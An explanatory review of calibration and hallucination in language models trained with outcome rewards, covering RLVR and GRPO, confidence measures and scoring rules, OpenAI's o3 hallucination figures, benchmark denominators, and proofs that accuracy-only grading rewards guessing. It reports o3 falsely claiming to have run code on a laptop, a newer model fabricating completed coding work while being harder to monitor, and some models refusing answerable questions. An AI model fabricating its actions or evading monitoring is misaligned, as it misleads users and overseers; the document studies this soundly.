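# Calibration and hallucination in language models trained with outcome rewards

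## What do outcome reward, hallucination and calibration mean?

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and produces its answers by sampling from them. Some of those answers are wrong, and a reader usually can't tell which ones from their tone. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

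Since about 2024, developers have trained many models, usually called reasoning models, with reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. This has made models much better at mathematics and programming. It may also have side effects, because models get no reward for admitting doubt. Researchers disagree about how large those side effects are and what causes them. Several groups have tried rewarding models for stating their confidence honestly or for declining to answer.

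### From pretraining to outcome rewards

Training begins with pretraining. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, whether or not the text is true. The result is called a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an approximation to the distribution of text in the training data.

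All training after that is post-training, and this is the stage that uses outcome rewards. An outcome reward is computed from the final answer or result alone, however the model got there. The most common way to train with outcome rewards is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced that name for the final stage of the models' training.

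One step of RLVR goes like this. The model receives a question whose answer the developers already have, typically a maths problem. It samples a chain of reasoning and then a final answer. A checker, usually an ordinary program, compares that answer with the reference (for programming tasks, it runs the code against tests). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write the standard reward for an answer y and a true answer t in a form equivalent to this:

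R(y, t) = 1 if y matches t, and 0 otherwise.

The training algorithm then shifts the model's probabilities, which reinforcement learning researchers call its policy, towards responses that scored well.

How far to shift them is the job of the algorithm, and a popular choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the response's advantage:

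Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and r is the list of rewards in the group. Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Under an outcome reward, every token in the response gets the same advantage, so a lucky guess at the end of a bad argument reinforces the argument too.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes groups of 16 responses. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the mean and the question doesn't push the model either way. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning*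 (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) links that division to overconfidence when outcomes are partly random.

The DeepSeek team applied this recipe directly to a base model, with one reward for correct answers and another for formatting the reasoning and answer correctly. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which helps explain why the method spread.

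Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that the checkers used for "verifiable" rewards can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. A reward of 1 therefore means only that the checker accepted the answer.

### Errors, hallucinations and confident errors

Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as a special case of errors, those that assert plausible falsehoods. A misspelled greeting or a program that doesn't compile is an error but not a hallucination. In their main example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

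That is an extrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the training data or the outside world. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. When the same team asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the correct answer is 1. By this standard, a wrong answer to a maths problem can also be a hallucination if it is plausible and the model asserts it.

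How confidently a model states an answer is separate from whether the answer is correct. For example, a model could answer "14 March" or "possibly 14 March, but the chance is about one in five". If the date is wrong, both responses contain the same error, but only the first misleads the reader about how much to rely on it. A test that counts correct answers scores both the same, as does the reward R above, which has no term for confidence.

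A model can also abstain, for instance by answering "I don't know", which makes the term "hallucination rate" ambiguous. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and abstains on 20. The wrong answers are 30% of all questions, 37.5% of the questions the model attempted, and 60% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Each of these could be called the "hallucination rate", so readers need to know the denominator to interpret the figure.

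### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers mostly measure a language model's confidence in one of three ways, and *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives typical formulas for them.

One measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the probability of the answer's tokens. The model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and the usual summary is their geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they have more tokens. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.71.

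Another measure of confidence is agreement between repeated samples. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 responses to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

The remaining reading is verbalized confidence. The prompt asks for a probability of being correct, and the model writes one out.

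These measures of confidence can differ widely in one model, even on one question. For example, a model might reason for two pages about a hard maths problem, conclude that the answer is 42, and write "42" with a token probability of 0.99. In 50 fresh attempts, it might reach 42 only 20 times, so agreement is 40%. When asked how confident it is, it might write "90%".

The token probability is high because it is measured at the final answer, after the reasoning has already determined what that answer will be. It mostly measures how likely the model is to copy out its own conclusion. Damani and colleagues give this explanation for the inflated token probabilities they saw after reasoning. Drawing fresh samples avoids the problem because the model reasons from the start each time.

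Even when a model answers without reasoning, it divides probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", as Nakkiran and colleagues note. Token probability therefore reflects uncertainty about both the fact and the phrasing.

Verbalized confidence has a different weakness. The model writes the number as ordinary text, and a correctness reward doesn't tie it to token probabilities, agreement or accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence on AIME problems averaged 0.92 and hardly varied, although its majority answer was almost never right. This evidence is thin because only 3 of the 50 cases yielded a usable confidence number.

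Agreement among a model's answers fails as a measure of confidence when the model repeats the same mistake. In the letter-counting example, all ten trials gave either 2 or 3, both wrong, so at least five gave the same wrong number. Measuring confidence by agreement would have put it at 50% or more.

Measured confidence also depends on the text that precedes an answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, held each answer fixed, and measured its token probability after different text. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also requested a confidence. With the bare question, the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With the original prompt, they looked overconfident in all 20. In 8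 of the 20, changing the context also reversed whether token probability or verbalized confidence had the lower calibration error. These were mostly small models answering without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not carry over to reasoning models. Still, a claim that a model is overconfident needs to state how its confidence was measured and with what prompt.

### Scoring confidence

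Suppose we have N answers, each with a confidence qᵢ between 0 and 1 and a result aᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Papers on this topic often use three scores.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin b, which holds n(b) answers, it takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence. It then averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

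ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and result:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

The best score on both is 0. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Pair every correct answer with every wrong one:

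AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For example, a model gives ten answers, and six are correct. It gives five of them a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are correct. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are correct.

The 0.9 bin has an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1, while the 0.6 bin has an accuracy of 0.4 and a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

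For the Brier score, the four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 0.6, the two right answers contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The sum is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225.

AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

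The same ten answers with other confidences attached can score very differently:

| Confidence on the ten answers (six correct) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five (four right), 0.6 on five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on the six right, 0.95 on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.361 | 1.00 |

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE. But its AUROC is at chance, so its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. With the model in the bottom row, a reader who knew to set the cut-off at 0.97 could pick out every error, but the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.95 are all wrong.

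Both faults raise the Brier score. Giving the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer would score 0.24 here. The model in the top row scores 0.225, because separating correct answers from incorrect ones lowers its score by 0.04 and overconfidence raises it by 0.025.

Measurements by Damani and colleagues show the same split. They trained a model with RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and measured its confidence in the same answers in several ways. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A probe, which is a linear classifier they trained on the model's internal activations to predict correctness, had an AUROC of 0.55 and an ECE of 0.10. The probe is better for a user who wants confidence numbers that are right on average, while token probability is better for sorting answers by how likely they are to be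 correct.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

Many of the best-known findings on calibration predate the term RLVR and concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well with it. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts the difficulties of the two methods. RLHF has to estimate a hidden reward from noisy judgements. In RLVR the reward is usually less noisy, but successes may be rare, and the method works only where the output can be checked.

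Training with GRPO doesn't mean that the rewards were verifiable, since the original version in *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model. A released model may also be trained with both kinds of reward. The final DeepSeek-R1 got rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and learned rewards for general requests. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, judged the 66,000 preference pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model. If a released model like this is overconfident, the outcome reward is only one possible cause. Experiments that apply only RLVR to a base model are much better evidence of the outcome reward's effect.

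OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's probabilities for the options A to D with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but post-training, which included RLHF, made its calibration significantly worse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) also found RLHF models badly miscalibrated, but flattening their probabilities with one fixed temperature adjustment largely corrected this on several tests. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities.

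These results concern learned reward models, which score the whole response and may give higher scores to a confident manner regardless of quality. They shouldn't be read as results about outcome rewards, because a checker that checks only the final answer can't reward manner directly. If RLVR produces overconfidence, it must do so through a different mechanism.

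## Do reasoning models hallucinate more than the models before them?

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a safety report released with them, suggests that both made things up more often than o1, an earlier reasoning model. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people, the hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

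OpenAI trained all three models with large-scale reinforcement learning on their reasoning, so the figures show a rise from one reasoning model to the next. They can't show the effect of adding such training to a model that lacked it, because the card's hallucination tests include no model without it.

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse, since smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Size can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini, another small reasoning model, has a PersonQA hallucination rate of 14.8%, slightly below o1's, according to the blog post *Tendency to make up actions?* (2025). OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct claims and more false ones, but said that understanding the cause would take more research.

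### More answers, both right and wrong

OpenAI reports accuracy and hallucination rate for each test, but not the share of questions the model declined to answer. It describes the tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if both figures were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to about 100%, and o1's PersonQA figures add up to 63%. The simplest reading is that both are shares of all questions and that the model declined the rest. The last two columns of this table are inferred from that reading, not reported by OpenAI. SimpleQA is a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers.

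| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

Accuracy could also be a share of all questions and the hallucination rate a share of attempts. In that case, o1 attempted 56% of PersonQA questions and o3 attempted 88%. On either reading, o3 answered many more questions than o1.

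Whether o3 did better than o1 on PersonQA depends on the penalty for errors. Suppose a correct answer gets one point, declining to answer gets zero, and an error loses c points. Over 100 questions, o1 scores 47 − 16c and o3 scores 59 − 33c, so o3 scores higher when c is below about 0.7. For example, o3 leads 59 to 47 if an error loses no points, but o1 leads 31 to 26 if an error loses one point.

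OpenAI called the effect minor on SimpleQA, and the gap in hallucination rates is smaller there than on PersonQA. But o3 gained only 2 correct answers per 100 questions and added 7 wrong ones, so a smaller share of its extra answers were correct than on PersonQA. The break-even penalty for a wrong answer falls to about 0.3 of the credit for a correct one. This estimate is imprecise because OpenAI rounds its figures, and a gap of 2 points could be anywhere from 1 to 3.

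The totals also allow a rough guess at where o3's extra PersonQA errors came from. It attempted about 29 more questions per 100 than o1 did. If it did as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, then it got 12 of the extra 29 right and 17 wrong. That is an accuracy of 41%, compared with 75% on the questions o1 attempted. In that case, o3 had lost no knowledge and made more errors because it answered questions that o1 would have declined. OpenAI didn't publish results for individual questions, so this remains a guess. The same explanation doesn't fit o4-mini, which attempted more questions than o1 and got fewer of them right.

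In *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a blog post named after the report, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the doubling of the hallucination rate from o1 to o3 interesting but wasn't sure it justified dozens of headlines. He noted that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. Without those details, outsiders can't rerun the test or check how OpenAI graded the answers. The version of the card he quoted had only the PersonQA results, so the early coverage couldn't compare them with the much smaller gap on SimpleQA.

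### Made-up actions and unsupported explanations

PersonQA and SimpleQA test whether a model can recall a fact. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, found that o3 also made false claims about its own actions. *Tendency to make up actions?* describes one example, in which o3 claimed that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. o3 has access to some tools, but it can't do this.

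An outcome reward could fail to discourage such behaviour, because a checker that looks only at the final answer would give full reward if the numbers were right, even though the laptop was imaginary. But the example doesn't show that this is how o3 came to make the claim, or that earlier models made such claims less often.

*Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, including o3, on 19 published reports of radiotherapy incidents. Each model received the background and a description of what happened, and was asked for the root causes, the lessons and the actions to take. Two medical physicists from a panel of five rated the output for each case without knowing which model had written it. Among other scores, they marked yes or no for whether the analysis contained fabricated, irrelevant or inaccurate information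 that the incident description didn't support.

On average, the physicists found such information in 61% of cases for o3, 32% for GPT-4o (an OpenAI model without reasoning training), 29% for xAI's Grok 3 and 11% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the 19 cases received two ratings, so 61% corresponds to 23 of 38 ratings and 32% to 12. The difference between o3 and GPT-4o was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the paired physicists agreed on this score 79% of the time.

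These numbers are for whole documents, so an analysis with one unsupported detail counts the same as one full of inventions, and a longer analysis has more chances to contain an error. Wang and colleagues didn't formally measure severity, but they describe the hallucinations as generally minor, mostly explanatory details that the incident report didn't justify, and say these usually didn't change the recommended actions. The gap was smaller when the physicists judged whether each root cause was correct. They judged 77% of o3's correct, compared with 88% of GPT-4o's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

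Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, had the lowest rate of the four. The study is therefore decent evidence that o3 embellished more than GPT-4o on this task, but weak evidence that reasoning models in general embellish more.

One of the 19 cases was a routine alert during daily imaging rather than an incident, with no harm to the patient and no failure in the workflow. Three of the four models still wrote root cause analyses, which the case description didn't adequately support. The fourth declined, and the experts who reviewed the case agreed with it, but its response failed all of the study's predefined measures.

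### Models that refuse and models that answer

The hallucination tests in OpenAI's system card compared o3 only with other reasoning models. A joint exercise that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in the summer of 2025 comes closer to comparing reasoning models with the models before them. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports results for o3 and o4-mini, the older-style GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models mostly ran with reasoning switched on. None of the models could browse the web in the hallucination tests.

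In one test, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning training. The test filled templates with names from Wikidata, a public database, to produce requests for details such as a date of birth or a short biography. A model could decline, but if it answered, a single wrong detail made the whole response a hallucination. OpenAI rated GPT-4o the best performer of the set.

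The Claude models had extremely low hallucination rates, but they got them by declining to answer almost ten times as often as OpenAI's reasoning models. Asked for a biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, a nineteenth-century American sculptor, Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information about her. o3 wrote a biography, which OpenAI presents as correct. But when a prompt asked how "the allegations" had affected the career of the poet and printer Asa Benveniste, o3 treated the allegations as real and replied that they couldn't have hurt him because he had died in 1990. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the false premise, and the two Claude models declined to answer.

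OpenAI also ran SimpleQA on all six models. Its own models, reasoning or not, nearly always attempted an answer, while the Claude models often refused. Yet the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. If one model answers all of 100 questions and another answers only 30, and each gets half of its answers right, the first makes 50 errors and the second makes 15, but the second model's answers are no more reliable.

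Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music and answered only a quarter of the rest correctly. Opus 4 refused 62% and answered half of the rest correctly. Both models were cautious, but on this subject they weren't good at picking the questions they could answer. A model that could identify exactly which questions it would get wrong would have refused all of those.

OpenAI suggests that its models did badly partly because it had optimized them assuming they could browse. It says these questions are almost trivial for current models with browsing on. The rates from these tests describe how models perform from memory alone, so they are useful for studying hallucination but don't estimate how often users encounter it.

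### Did later models reverse the rise?

OpenAI launched GPT-5, a system that includes reasoning models, in August 2025. In its account of the joint exercise, OpenAI described GPT-5 as significantly less likely to hallucinate than its earlier models. Figures for later models come from tests very different from PersonQA. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations*, a news report on a later system card, describes a test in which an AI grader with web access judged responses to thousands of prompts that imitate real ChatGPT conversations.

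In that test, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. Both rates rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's 0.8% is not comparable with o3's 33% on PersonQA, which OpenAI designed to elicit hallucinations. PersonQA also has one result per question, whereas the 0.8% is a share of all claims, including the many easy ones in ordinary conversations.

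For models from different developers, the most useful record is a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its first version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The company publishes accuracy as a share of all questions, but it defines the hallucination rate differently:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

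The denominator leaves out everything the model got right.

This definition explains a high figure from April 2026, when The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported a hallucination rate of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The 86% agrees with Artificial Analysis's own numbers. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). So it answered 37% of all questions wrong, out of the 43% it didn't get right, and 37/43 is 86%. Of the questions it attempted, it got about 39% wrong, not 86%.

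In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The same arithmetic works for any model with two published figures, assuming that both come from the same settings. The table applies it to three models on the first version and two on the second, so most of the breakdown is inferred. Because of rounding, some rows don't add up to exactly 100%.

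| Model and test version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate as defined above | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, v1 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, v1 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

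GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had similar accuracy, which suggests similar knowledge. But Gemini declined or only partly answered about half of the questions it didn't get right, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did so. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain in net score over GPT-5.4 to knowledge and found only a modest improvement in hallucination.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Applying Artificial Analysis's definition to the PersonQA figures gives o3 a hallucination rate of 80% and o4-mini a rate of 75%, although o4-mini gave more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model is good. In June 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning. It probably declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know, which for a model of that size would be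 most of the test.

The net score is harder to raise by declining to answer, because a model that declines every question scores 0. The best models have improved a great deal on this measure. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test, Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 33. On the harder October version, the top three scores were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

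The early 2025 pattern of newer reasoning models giving more wrong answers didn't persist across the industry. Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a strong reasoning model can answer many questions correctly and still decline those it can't answer. But progress has been uneven. GPT-5.5 still attempted almost every question a year after o3. The tests also changed, so results from o1 to the models of late 2026 can't be plotted on a single curve.

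The trade-off between o1 and o3 still appears among some of the October leaders. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 9 more questions right per 100 and about 17 more wrong. It scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a correct answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. But its net score isn't among the top three, so with so few errors, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

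Developers have also begun to measure the kind of falsehood that Transluce found. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst report, describes a simulation in which OpenAI ran its newest model on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra fabricated completed work at a sharply lower rate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, although it concerns reports of work done and not factual recall. OpenAI also says in the card that Astra's monitorability, or how well an observer can detect what the model is doing, is lower than Sol's. The measured rate of fabrication could therefore have dropped partly because Astra's fabrications were harder to catch, though a false claim to have finished a task is easier to check than most false claims.

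### Why released models can't isolate the effect of the reward

The rise in hallucination from o1 to o3 may not be a result of more training with outcome rewards, because companies usually change many things between models, and several of those changes affect hallucination directly. Outcome rewards are still a plausible cause, since the rise coincided with more of this training, and a model that gets no reward for declining to answer has no reason to decline.

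Model size and training data can affect PersonQA scores. OpenAI acknowledges the effect of size in its explanation for o4-mini. It filters its training data to reduce personal information, and a stricter filter would leave a model with fewer facts about people. The model's PersonQA score would then change even if the reward stayed the same.

Access to tools also matters. o3 and o4-mini can search the web while reasoning, but not in a test without browsing. A model that has learned to look things up may have had little practice at saying that it doesn't know. This would be an effect of the training setup, and it could appear under many different rewards.

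Hallucination rates also depend on how developers train their models to refuse. The contrast between o3 and the Claude 4 models shows how much this can vary between reasoning models, and not all refusals come from doubt. In the joint exercise, Sonnet 4 cited privacy when it declined to say where the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee got married, while Opus 4 correctly named the building. A privacy rule like this lowers the hallucination rate on questions about people, regardless of the model's knowledge. Privacy may also explain some of the 37% of PersonQA questions that o1 left unanswered.

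Switching off reasoning in a released model doesn't help much either, because this changes how much the model writes before it answers but not the parameters that training produced. The amount of reasoning also seems to make little difference to recall. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 57% at its highest effort setting and 56% at the next one down. This makes sense because a model can't work out a fact such as a stranger's date of birth by reasoning.

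Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate doesn't show that outcome rewards are harmless either, because Google may have added other training to counteract their effects. Experiments that apply only the outcome reward to a base model avoid this problem.

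## Why does scoring only correct answers reward guessing?

If an exam gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student who doesn't know the answer should guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models keep hallucinating for much the same reason. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. It appeared in *Nature* and revises their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

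In November 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek were asked what "PGGB" stands for. One reply was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another was the name of an investment fund, and the third was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the models answered "I don't know".

According to the team, pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible but made-up claims. They say later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but developers compare models mainly by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining.

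### When does a guess pay?

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, giving that answer has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0. Answering is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible responses being correct, as long as the grader accepts at least one of a finite set of responses and never accepts an abstention.

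How much a model gains by guessing depends on how many possible answers a question has. Suppose a model knows 300 of 1,000 birthdays. If it guesses the other 700, it gets about 2 more right and 698 wrong. On multiple-choice questions with four options, 700 guesses would get about 175 right and 525 wrong. Guessing raises accuracy in both cases, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer.

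Now suppose an error loses L points. The expected score of answering becomes:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than the correctness threshold, L/(1 + L). The table shows the expected score of answering for four values of p.

| Penalty L | Correctness threshold | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
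| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer if an error loses one point and abstain if it loses three. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Partial credit for abstaining leads to the same choices. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, answering again has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they think it is easier to understand.

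Neither version is new. Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers. Choosing L is difficult because an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

### Why does pretraining produce made-up facts?

The team's account of pretraining relates generating text to the simpler task of judging whether a text is valid. It doesn't depend on how answers are scored.

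Take a set of plausible texts, of which some are valid and the rest contain errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid ones. A classifier has to label texts as valid or not. Half of its test comes from the training distribution, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. Any language model can act as this classifier if we label a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

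err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_class is the classifier's error rate, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the texts the model rates above the threshold.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of mistake the classifier can make. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there. If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model gives that text a probability at or below the threshold. But when δ is small, the model must put about as much total probability in that range as the training data does. Valid texts in that range can have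 a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

A birthday that never appears in the training data shows how strong the bound can be. Suppose the training texts always answer such questions with a date, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. It is wrong 99.7% of the time. Each date falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right to reject the half of the test made up of errors and wrong to reject the valid half, so err_class is 0.5. The theorem counts both the true date and "I don't know" as valid responses, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell good spelling from bad, and pretrained models rarely misspell words.

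A small δ is a weaker form of calibration than a low ECE, because δ compares the model with its training text at only one threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a constant (and rescaling so they all sum to 1) would reduce the training loss.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a special case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They studied arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from anything else it has learned. They showed that a calibrated model hallucinates such facts at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, even if the data contain no errors. The proof uses an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things seen only once, the next observation has about a 20% chance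 of being something new.

The earlier theorem left out questions and abstentions. The *Nature* version includes both and says that, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in the data. The number m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The error rate is the share of responses that are wrong, counting abstentions as responses, when questions are drawn from the same distribution as the training examples.

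The team summarizes this result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. That bound is about right for very large datasets. With δ = 0, the formula gives 19% for a billion examples but 8% for a million.

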